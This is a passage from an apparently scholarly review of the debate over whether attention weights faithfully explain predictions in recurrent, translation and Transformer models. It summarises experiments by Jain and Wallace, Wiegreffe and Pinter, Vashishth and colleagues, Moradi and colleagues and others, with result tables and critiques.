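The earlier example of a review with both "superb" and "brilliant" supports this. A heatmap that highlights "superb" shows a true reason for the classification, even if a second heatmap highlights "brilliant".

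Jain and Wallace reply in the revised paper that several plausible explanations may exist, but that a model should then highlight all of them. They accept that others may be satisfied with a heatmap that shows enough evidence for the output, but not all of it. But they maintain that nobody can conclude that the model made its prediction *because* it attended to the input in one particular way.

Requiring attention to highlight all the evidence seems too strict. A doctor who gives one good reason for a diagnosis has explained something, even if there were others. But the weaker claim, that attention shows one sufficient set of evidence, also has a problem in recurrent classifiers. When almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same output, the hidden states at most positions are sufficient, including the one at "was". Sufficiency then doesn't distinguish the highlighted words from the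 rest, so a reader learns very little from the high weight on "waste".

The second objection therefore shows that the existence of an alternative heatmap isn't enough to prove the original wrong. The alternatives still show that in many of these texts the output doesn't depend much on which positions the model attends to. Where it does, as in the positive diabetes records, the heatmap is much more likely to show a reason for the output.

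Wiegreffe and Pinter concede a good deal of this. They say the outcome depends on what people want from an explanation. If a plausible story is enough, other stories are no objection, and the proper test is to ask people. If an explanation has to show which inputs were responsible for the output, they agree that alternatives matter and see value in the counterfactual method. In their own experiments, they found attention distributions far from the original ones for some tasks, and they wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

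### Can anyone intervene on attention alone?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) raise a different objection, drawn from philosophy of science. They accept Jain and Wallace's conclusion that attention is not explanation but reject the argument for it. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Testing such an explanation requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while holding the other relevant variables fixed. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, finding the direct effect requires changing A while holding B fixed.

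Grimsley and colleagues argue that altering attention weights fails this condition. Attention is the last stage of a longer computation, and the relevant system includes the earlier layers, which are connected to the weights in complicated ways. In their view, neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith held enough of that system fixed, and nobody could with a deep network. They conclude that attention, by definition, can't be a causal explanation. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones, which derive a result from a structure instead of tracing its causes. Their example is the proof, based on the layout of Königsberg's bridges, that no one could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk.

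They also point out that an explanation can be counterintuitive and still be true. If weight on an odd word gives the right output, the model may have learned a real connection between that word and the class, so the strangeness of an adversarial heatmap is not evidence that it is a false explanation.

Their main argument is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Jain and Wallace ran the encoder first, then replaced the attention weights while keeping the hidden states and the output layer unchanged. This broke the link from the hidden states to the weights, as an intervention should, since otherwise the experimenter would also be changing the causes of the weights. A neural network is unusually easy to intervene on because its operator can read and set every number in it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues even remark that, in one sense, researchers already know every cause and effect at the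 lowest level of such a model. Researchers still lack a causal account at a level people can use.

Other researchers have taken the same view of interventions in general. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage to their parts, treats the graph of a network's computations as a causal graph. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner use Woodward's account to defend interventions inside networks, though Grimsley and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from it. Millière and Buckner still consider attention patterns alone too weak a basis for conclusions about how information flows.

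Such interventions are now routine. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one in which researchers save an internal activation while a classifier processes one input and insert it while the classifier processes another. If this raises the score for a class such as "vacuum cleaner" enough to change the prediction, they conclude that the activation drives the prediction.

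Two parts of the philosophical objection remain, one of which concerns single weights. Because the weights have to sum to 1, lowering the weight on "waste" while holding the others fixed gives the output layer a kind of input it never saw in training. Serrano and Smith's renormalization avoids that problem by raising every other weight. An experiment can thus isolate the effect of the whole attention distribution, but the effect of changing one weight always includes the effect of changing the others.

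A word influences the output through its own hidden state, the hidden states of other words, and the attention weights. Replacing the weights tests only the last of these. Grimsley and colleagues are right that whether "waste" made the review negative depends on a larger system than the attention component. Answering that question requires changing the word and letting everything computed from it change too.

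## Altering the attention weights in paired-text and translation models

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of single-text and paired-text classifiers but did not test translation models. In 2019, Vashishth and colleagues made similar alterations to all three kinds of model. When every word was given equal weight, their single-text review classifiers did almost as well as before, while their paired-text and translation models lost about half their performance. They concluded that attention reflects the model's reasoning in paired-text and translation models but not in single-text classifiers.

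The losses are large and consistent across datasets. In the paired-text models, though, they result from the network's architecture and don't show that the highlighted words drove the answer.

### Equal, random and shuffled weights

Vashishth and colleagues trained two recurrent designs for each kind of task. They gave every position the same weight (a baseline Wiegreffe and Pinter had also used), drew weights at random, or shuffled the model's own weights. They applied equal and random weights either throughout training and testing or only when testing a normally trained model. They shuffled weights only during testing.

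The table gives the results for the designs with Bahdanau-style attention. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the two translation datasets, where they are BLEU scores.

| Dataset | Normal score | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
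| SNLI (entailment) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (question answering) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI (questions on short stories) | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k (English-German captions) | 31.3 BLEU | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary (English-German) | 12.6 BLEU | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Training with equal weights shows whether a network can learn the task without weighting some inputs more than others. Altering the weights only in testing shows how much a trained network relies on the weights it computes, which is closer to what a reader of heatmaps wants to know. By this test, review classifiers do rely on their weights to some extent. Shuffling the weights lowered the hierarchical network's score on Yelp by 10.7 points, from 65.8.

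Part of the drop in test performance may come from the unfamiliar input that altered weights create. On Multi30k, a system trained with equal weights still reached 20.9 BLEU, but a normal system given equal weights only in testing fell to 1.9. In translation, errors also build up because each wrong word becomes part of the decoder's input for the next one.

### Comparing BLEU with accuracy

BLEU measures how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in a human reference translation:

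$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\bigl(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\bigr) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that the reference also contains. The middle factor lowers the score when the translation ($c$ words) is shorter than the reference ($r$ words).

Suppose the reference is "we want to make this material accessible to everyone" and a system writes "available" in place of "accessible". The translation matches 8 of 9 single words, 6 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.19 and its fourth root is 0.66, which gives a BLEU score of 66 even though the translation is just as good. Researchers normally pool these counts over a whole test set.

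A point of BLEU is therefore not equivalent to a point of accuracy. Vashishth and colleagues compared tasks by expressing each fall as a percentage of the normal score. With equal weights in training and testing, their tables give average falls of 0.6% for single texts, 49.7% for paired texts and 51.3% for translation. (The text of their paper gives 0.1% for single texts, which doesn't match the tables.)

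These percentages understate the damage to the SNLI entailment classifier because they don't account for guessing, which gets about 33% on SNLI's three classes and 50% on IMDB's two. The IMDB classifier had beaten guessing by 40.7 points and lost 0.8 of them, or 2%. The SNLI classifier had beaten it by 42.4 points and lost 41.8, or 99%.

### Why the entailment model falls to chance

The entailment networks that Vashishth and colleagues used have no bypass, so the hypothesis reaches the classifier only by shaping the weights over the premise. Equal weights remove that influence:

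$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i(\text{hypothesis})\, h_i^{\text{premise}} \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i^{\text{premise}}$$

The classifier then predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis without any information about the hypothesis, and its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about chance. A review classifier with equal weights still receives the hidden state of every word, so the same alteration removes far less information.

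The question-answering models have the same bottleneck. With equal weights in training and testing, accuracy on bAbI was still 43% to 52%, presumably because the text that did reach the classifier narrowed down the possible answers.

The effect of removing attention depends heavily on whether the model has a direct route for the hypothesis. Rocktäschel and colleagues' original entailment model had one and lost only 1.4 points without attention. Vashishth and colleagues based their second paired-text design on this model but seem to have left out the direct route, since their version also fell to 33.9%.

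The large loss is thus a property of networks where the second text affects the output only through attention, not of paired-text tasks in general. It also can't confirm Proposition 4.1, the claim that attention over a single text is merely a gate, because the network's structure alone would produce the loss.

These networks plainly need their attention weights, but the weights could still highlight the wrong words. For example, training could make the hidden state at the first word of every premise favor "entailment", the one at the second word favor "neutral" and the one at the last word favor "contradiction". The second encoder and the scoring formula would then only have to put the weight on the position for the right answer. For the premise "A man sleeps" and the hypothesis "A man is running", the heatmap would highlight "sleeps", which looks sensible. For the same premise and the hypothesis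 "A person is asleep", it would highlight "A", which explains nothing. Making the weights equal would reduce this network to chance, and shuffling them would usually change its answers. Real networks are unlikely to work so crudely, but the accuracy figures would look the same if they did.

Bastings and Filippova conclude more cautiously, and fairly, that findings from text classification may not generalize to tasks where attention is crucial.

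Vashishth and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's test of removing one weight, which measures the effect of a particular position. In paired-text and translation models, removing the highest weight changed the output much more than removing a random one. In single-text classifiers, the difference was small even when the two weights differed greatly in size. This is better evidence for the heatmaps than the loss of accuracy, although the test compares the top position only with a random one and measures the effect of hidden states rather than words.

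### Self-attention

Vashishth and colleagues also tested Transformers, where the difference between single-text and other tasks disappeared. They fine-tuned BERT for single and paired texts, trained a Transformer to translate, and shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three tasks, including single-text classification.

They attribute this to Proposition 4.1 not applying to self-attention. A simpler explanation is that BERT uses self-attention to combine words, so shuffling the attention weights in several layers damages the hidden states. Shuffling the weights after a recurrent encoder leaves the encoder's hidden states intact. The experiment shows that BERT needs its attention, but not which words led to a particular label.

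In the translation Transformer, shuffling the attention weights did the most damage at the start of the decoder and in the decoder's attention over the source. Vashishth and colleagues note that this nearly stops the flow of information from encoder to decoder. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) injected scores from explanation methods into the attention of translation models. Replacing the decoder's attention over the source with these scores often caused large drops in BLEU. The scores did less harm in the encoder's self-attention, where some of them improved translation.

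### What people thought of the heatmaps

Vashishth and colleagues also showed people 200 examples each from IMDB and bAbI, half with the model's own weights and half with shuffled weights. The raters judged whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the model's prediction. They largely agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for IMDB and 0.82 for bAbI (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

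| | Prediction right, words relevant | Prediction right, words not relevant | Prediction wrong, words relevant | Prediction wrong, words not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, own weights | 79.5% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| IMDB, shuffled | 9.5% | 74.5% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| bAbI, own weights | 97% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 9.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% | 63.5% |

People found the models' own attention weights sensible for 84% of reviews and 98.5% of stories. This shows that the heatmaps are plausible, but not that they faithfully show what drove the output.

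With shuffled weights, the IMDB review classifier was still right 84% of the time, usually with the highest weights on irrelevant words, but the bAbI model was right only 24% of the time. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights give a reason for the prediction in bAbI but not in IMDB.

For bAbI this is quite persuasive, even allowing for the model's architecture. If a story says that Mary went to the garden and John went to the kitchen, a model that answers "Where is Mary?" from a weighted sum of the story needs to favor the garden over the kitchen. Even among the shuffled stories, the model was right in 43% of those where the top words happened to look relevant and in 19% of the others. The first group has only about 22 stories, so the comparison is rough.

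One of their film reviews reads "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The top weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad". They cite these weights as a sign of gating, because the weights select words of both sentiments and the output layer then determines the overall sentiment. This heatmap would still show a reader which words carried sentiment, but not which of them prevailed.

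### Altering one translated word at a time

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested whether each word of a translation depended on attention, which BLEU can't show. They trained a two-layer LSTM system to translate from German to English and let it produce its normal translations. At each step they altered the attention weights, recorded whether the system still chose the same word, and restored everything before the next step, so a change at one word couldn't affect later ones.

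They looked separately at function words, such as "the" and "is", and content words, which carry most of the meaning. Function words, including punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, made up 68% of the 139,465 output tokens.

| Alteration | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shuffled so that another position is on top | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
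| Top position's weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| Unchanged under at least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the encoder's last hidden state | 20% | 2% |
| Only the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Top position's weight kept, the rest spread equally | 86% | 86% |

In one sentence, the system translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of the attention on "verfügbar". It still wrote "accessible" when "verfügbar" had no weight and "alle" ("everyone") had the most. Moradi and colleagues reason that a decision shouldn't have contradictory justifications, so attention is unreliable for any word that stays the same after such a change. They call 68% and 21% lower bounds because weights they didn't try might leave more words unchanged.

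The figures are lower bounds on how many words have an alternative set of weights, but not on how many heatmaps are misleading. Because a decoder keeps only the most probable word, a thorough enough search might find an alternative for nearly every word, even where the original weights highlighted the right source word.

The results for content words in the same table are more favorable. Removing the top position changed 85% of these words, and the top position alone reproduced 83%. So for most content words, the hidden state with the most weight was necessary, in that the word changed without it, and nearly sufficient. This is much stronger than the usual result for recurrent review classifiers, where removing the top position seldom changed the decision.

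Some of this difference comes from the size of the output vocabulary, as Serrano and Smith expected. With 50,000 words to choose from, a small shift in probability can replace "accessible" with "available", which counts as a change. The 83% figure is less open to this objection because a large vocabulary makes it harder for one position to reproduce the exact word, though the figure concerns a hidden state rather than a source word.

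The results differed for function words. The model still produced about half of them when the weights were equal, but only 9% when all the weights were zero, and those were all commas. To produce most function words, the model apparently needs some information from the German sentence, but not from one particular position. As with "ladies and gentlemen", much of the information comes from the English words already written.

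The same goes for content words in fixed phrases. The words most likely to survive at least one alteration included "bit" (88%), "course" (87%) and "fact" (78%), which often appear in "a little bit", "of course" and "in fact". "Just" survived only 29% of the time.

The model still produced the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases after the attention weights were altered. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to certain units in the decoder that, according to earlier evidence, keep track of the translation's length. Ending too early is a common reason why translation systems leave out part of a sentence, but the attention weights at the last step probably wouldn't show a developer why the system stopped.

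### Training a translation system to depend on its weights

The same team turned these alterations into a measure of faithfulness in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021). An output word passes a test if it changes when they remove the top weight, make all the weights equal or shuffle them. The faithfulness of a model $M$ is

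$$F(M) = \frac{\text{output words that pass the tests}}{\text{all output words}}$$

A normal German-English system scored 76% for content words and 32% for function words when a word had to pass all three tests. These scores are close to 100% minus the 2019 figures. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, the measure allows for degrees and uses no human alignments.

They then trained systems to score higher. The usual training loss rewards a high probability for the correct translation. They added a term that rewards a low probability for the system's own choice, $\hat{y}$, when the weights are wrong:

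$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_k \lambda_k \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \text{alteration } k)$$

Training with this loss from the start worked poorly because the system hadn't yet learned to translate, so they trained normally first and added the new term afterwards. They also capped the reward once the probability of the original word fell to about 8%, since the term could otherwise grow without limit and interfere with translation.

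| | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after | BLEU, before | BLEU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 78% | 89% | 33% | 82% | 19.68 | 20.40 |
| German to English | 76% | 89% | 32% | 86% | 24.85 | 25.21 |

The BLEU figures are averages over three training runs, and the ordinary systems received extra training to make the comparison fair. In one example, the ordinary system translated "es ist alles hier" as "it's all right", and altering its attention didn't change the result, apparently because the common English phrase outweighed the German word "hier". The retrained system correctly wrote "it's all here".

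Systems trained against one alteration also did better on the others. In Czech to English, after training against shuffling, the share of function words that changed rose from 48% to 97% when the weights were made equal. This suggests that the training made the system depend more on attention in general, not just respond to one test. When Moradi and colleagues trained a German-English system to concentrate its attention on fewer words, its scores hardly moved, at 76% and 33%, so sharper weights were no more faithful by this measure.

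Their scores for different types of word in German to English closely resemble Ghader and Monz's measurements of how much attention fell on the source words that human annotators had linked:

| Type of word | Attention on linked source words (Ghader and Monz) | Faithfulness score, ordinary system | Faithfulness score, retrained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| Nouns | 68% | 63% | 87% |
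| Adjectives | 66% | 68% | 87% |
| Verbs | 49% | 47% | 80% |
| Pronouns | 45% | 42% | 78% |
| Particles | 36% | 13% | 63% |

The similarity is informative because the two studies used different systems and methods. Where attention matches the human alignment well, the output also tends to depend on the weights. The scores help explain how a system can translate verbs accurately even when its attention is scattered, since about half of the verbs stayed the same after at least one alteration.

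However, the measure counts a word as faithful if the output changes along with the weights, so even the imaginary entailment network that used positions as a code could score very well. Training on the same tests makes this weakness more of a concern, because it rewards the system for depending on its weights whether or not they fall on relevant words. Moradi and colleagues come close to Vashishth and colleagues' inference when they write that attention in translation is "clearly useful and by and large it must be faithful", but attention can be useful without being faithful.

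A low score for function words may also not be a fault. If the English words already written determine "of", a heatmap of the German sentence is incomplete, but the choice is still sensible. Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that developers might prefer to leave function words out of the new loss. They also expect larger models to score lower, because stronger decoders are better at predicting the next word.

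### Raising and lowering attention to a relevant word

Later experiments avoid some of these problems by altering attention to one word that ought to matter. A German translation of "I bought a lamp. It is broken" needs *sie* for "it", because *Lampe* is feminine. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) tested whether Transformers choose such pronouns by attending to the noun. Their models ranked translations that differed only in the pronoun.

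They set one head's attention from the pronoun to a relevant word at 0.01 or 0.99 and kept the proportions among the other words the same. In the smaller of their two model types, the most influential head attended from the pronoun to the noun in the German text. Lowering this weight cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it added more than 5. For this head, attention to the noun clearly affected the choice of pronoun.

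Other heads gave the relevant word a lot of weight but had no such effect. In a larger multilingual model translating into French, four encoder heads attended from the English pronoun to its noun. Altering them made no difference, even though a heatmap of one of these heads would look like an ideal explanation.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found the same in language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the attention weight in two high-attention heads of one model from 0.01 to 0.99 and saw no significant change in accuracy. They suspect that other heads supply the same information. The output may therefore have depended on the word without depending on any single head's attention to it.

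This work also shows why BLEU is a poor guide to such effects. When Mąka and colleagues trained one head to attend more to the relevant word, pronoun accuracy rose by 2.7 points, while BLEU fell from 21.41 to 21.33. Few words in a text depend on context in this way, so getting them right barely changes the score on a test set.

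## Retraining classifiers with fixed, borrowed or opposed attention

When someone changes the attention weights of a trained network, its encoder and output layer are still fitted to the old weights. Retraining removes this mismatch by letting the rest of the network adapt. It also answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that Jain and Wallace never showed a model that would produce the counterfactual weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own four tests all involve training new networks, mostly versions of the BiLSTM from Jain and Wallace's study, on that study's two-class datasets.

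They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true positives that the network finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A useless classifier can have a fairly high F1. One that labels every example positive scores about 0.67 on film reviews, half of which are positive, and 0.33 on the Diabetes records, where one patient in five has the disease.

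### Equal weights from the start

The first test checks whether a task needs attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the network with the same fixed weight on every word and compared it with the ordinary network. The last column of the table comes from a different experiment, in which Tutek and Šnajder (2020, *Staying True to Your Word*) trained similar networks normally and made the weights equal after training.

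| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights throughout | Fall | Fall when the weights become equal after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 drops to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

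Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets could not settle the question, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both and kept SST as a borderline case. In the earlier experiments, a small effect from shuffling the weights is therefore weak evidence against attention in general if the task can be learned just as well with equal weights.

A network can depend on its attention even when the task doesn't require it. On 20 Newsgroups, training with equal weights barely lowers performance, while imposing them on a normally trained network lowers it about twelve times as much. The two networks have apparently learned different ways to tell hockey from baseball. Training with equal weights is therefore a good test for choosing datasets, but readers can't use it to judge whether to trust the heatmap of a particular trained network.

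### How much attention varies between random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted to find out how unusual Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights were. They trained the ordinary network from eight random seeds, which set its initial parameters, and measured the JSD between the resulting attention distributions on each test text.

Attention hardly changed from seed to seed on SST, but on Diabetes it varied a great deal for patients without the disease. Jain and Wallace's search had easily found distant alternatives for those same patients, which is less impressive if ordinary retraining also produces them.

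This works well as a yardstick, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to defend heatmaps. Two hospitals could train the same network on the same records from different random seeds, get the same "no diabetes" for a patient, and see different words highlighted. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, compared ten seeds for recurrent and convolutional classifiers and found that 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds on average. Diabetes was again the least stable dataset and SST one of the most stable, although Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, found a wide spread on SST with a simpler recurrent network.

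Madhyastha and Jain hold that the factors behind a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. That seems too strong, because two networks can reach the same label in different ways, and two different heatmaps can then both be faithful, each to its own network. Gradient and LIME scores also changed with the seed in their experiments, which suggests that the networks differed in more than their attention. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) likewise reports different word rankings from classifiers that made the same predictions and differed only in their initial parameters. A reader should therefore not take one network's heatmap as a fact about diabetes, even if it is faithful to that network.

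A newer experiment supports the earlier explanation for the patients without diabetes, that no particular word marks their records. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa, a Transformer text encoder, with different seeds to sort ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". Explanations from different copies were almost identical. Then they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, which made its sentences much like the records of patients without diabetes. The classifiers could still learn the task perfectly, but for this class the correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7. The explanations came from relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers to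 the words, and not from raw attention weights.

### Borrowed weights

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network. This network processes each word without access to its neighbors, then adds up the results using the supplied weights. The weights for each text stay fixed in both training and testing.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
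|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Borrowed from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Borrowed from an LSTM with opposed attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The fourth row belongs to the last test, described below. The third row shows that the simple network scored higher on every dataset with the borrowed weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDB it matched the LSTM that supplied the weights, which had scored 0.902. With the borrowed weights, it also outperformed an LSTM trained with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent".

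This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary. It is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, which concerns one particular model, because the simple network doesn't use the LSTM's hidden states or output layer. Its score also measures agreement with the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out as a test of faithfulness.

In the earlier example of "dull film about trains", with the same scores, a word-by-word network keeps all the evidence at "dull", while an LSTM that puts most of its attention weight there may have spread the evidence over all four hidden states.

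| Weights | Probability of "positive", word-by-word network | Probability of "positive", LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on "dull", 0.1 on each other word | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| 0.25 on every word | 0.27 | 0.057 |
| 0.7 on "trains", 0.1 on each other word | 0.40 | 0.057 |

The LSTM's attention is an excellent guide for the other network, although its own output hardly depends on where the weight falls.

The borrowed weights may also carry information about context. In "the plot is dull but the acting is wonderful", a network that processes each word separately can't determine which half matters more. An LSTM that processes the whole sentence can put its weight on "wonderful" and so pass on its own classification. Some of the gain from borrowing could come from this, and the experiment doesn't separate it from the gain from identifying informative words.

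Experiments with images support the same conclusion. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, copied the attention of a pretrained image network into a new one, which learned everything else from scratch. The new network classified 85.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.0% for a network trained entirely from scratch and 85.7% for the pretrained network after fine-tuning. When the attention came from an untrained network, accuracy fell to 72.7%. The pretrained network's attention carried over much useful information but did not make the new network work the same way, since the new network's features were no more like those of the fine-tuned network than were the features of a network trained entirely from scratch.

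Borrowing can also fail when nothing is wrong with the weights. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested attention from 20 pretrained networks in 11 families. Attention from seven families helped a standard network, while attention from the other four made it up to 5.1 percentage points worse than no borrowing. The harm disappeared when they added the lending network's extra architectural components, with random initial values, to the borrowing network. The four families' attention worked well in their own networks, so a bad score for borrowed weights may reflect a mismatch between two networks. This matters for how to read the fourth row of the table above.

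### Training a network to attend elsewhere

The fourth test is the most direct reply to Jain and Wallace. Instead of searching for different weights one text at a time, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new network $a$ to give the same outputs as the original network $b$ with different attention. For each text the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,i}}{\alpha_{b,i}}$$

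The first term penalizes any difference in the outputs. The second rewards distance between the attention distributions, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens that reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is related to the JSD but has no upper limit. The correct labels don't appear in the loss, so the new network learns the task only by imitation.

The next table gives the best F1 they obtained with an average JSD above 0.4.

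| Dataset | F1, original | F1, opposed attention | TVD between outputs | JSD between attention distributions (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So some networks have the same accuracy but quite different attention, and each uses a single trained component to compute its weights for every text. The objection that no model would produce such weights does not apply to these networks.

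The retrained network's weights are less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found, though. One IMDB review contains the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The text-by-text search moved all the weight onto a single arbitrary word, while the retrained network kept a weight above 0.1 on several words. In both cases, the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed above 0.998.

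### The trade-off curve

By varying $\lambda$, Wiegreffe and Pinter traced how much the outputs change as attention moves further from the original.

| $\lambda$ | IMDB: JSD | IMDB: TVD | IMDB: F1 | Diabetes: JSD | Diabetes: TVD | Diabetes: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| 0.0002 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.906 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
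| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

They plotted the change in attention (JSD) on the horizontal axis and the change in output (TVD) on the vertical axis. A convex curve starts flat and rises late, so attention can change a lot before the outputs change much. A concave curve rises steeply from the start, so even a modest change in attention changes the outputs considerably. They read a convex curve as support for "attention is not explanation" and a concave curve as evidence against it.

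Most of the curves were convex, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept as support for Jain and Wallace. On SST, attention could move almost as far as possible without changing the output. But Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had moved attention further, with less change in output, than any retrained network did, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call that earlier result a considerable exaggeration. The curve's shape also depends on the class. For patients with diabetes it was close to concave, which fits the earlier finding that a few words nearly decide those cases.

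The film review results seem to support Jain and Wallace more than this balanced verdict suggests. At the highest $\lambda$ in the table, the opposed network's attention weights barely overlap with the original's, yet its F1 is 0.888, higher than the 0.879 of a network with equal weights. But on Diabetes, the opposed network's F1 falls to 0.645, below the 0.706 for equal weights.

### Why opposed weights make poor guides

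Wiegreffe and Pinter's main evidence on the other side comes from using the attention weights of opposed networks, trained with $\lambda = 0.001$, in the word-by-word network. On IMDB, the opposed LSTM scored 0.905 with its own weights, but the word-by-word network scored only 0.700 with them, not much better than answering "positive" every time. On SST, the word-by-word network scored 0.592, worse than always answering "positive". Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the label, which opposed training can't easily replace.

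The loss function makes this result hard to avoid. Putting a weight of 0.5 on a word that had 0.001 in the original adds 0.5 × ln 500 = 3.1 to the KL term, while putting it on a word that had 0.2 adds only 0.46. The opposed network therefore gets most of its reward for attending to words that the original ignored. Since the original attends to informative words, the opposed network attends to uninformative ones, which are of little use to a network that sees each word in isolation. Even equal weights give a better result, 0.863 on IMDB.

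The opposed LSTM does well with the same weights presumably because its encoder moves the evidence to the positions that receive the weight. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found support for this by running the experiment in two ways. They first carried over all the parameters of the trained network and optimized for different attention, then trained a new network, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done. They also tried a two-layer Transformer with one attention head.

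| IMDB | Normal accuracy | Different attention, original parameters carried over | Different attention, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 90% | 76% | 90% |
| Transformer | 89% | 71% | 87% |

In all four altered networks the JSD was between 0.62 and 0.67, close to the maximum. Meister and colleagues suggest that the altered networks keep their accuracy by redistributing information among the hidden states. The Transformer behaved much like the BiLSTM, but it is too small to represent BERT well, let alone a current language model.

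Wen and colleagues trained opposed networks on seven classification datasets and again compared attention with the mutual information between each hidden state and the output. The correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. Attention had moved to other words but still tended to fall on the most informative hidden states, so the information must have moved too.

If so, the opposed heatmap fairly represents which hidden states its network uses but is a poor guide to which words matter. The original heatmap could have the same fault without anyone noticing, because the words it highlights happen to be sensible.

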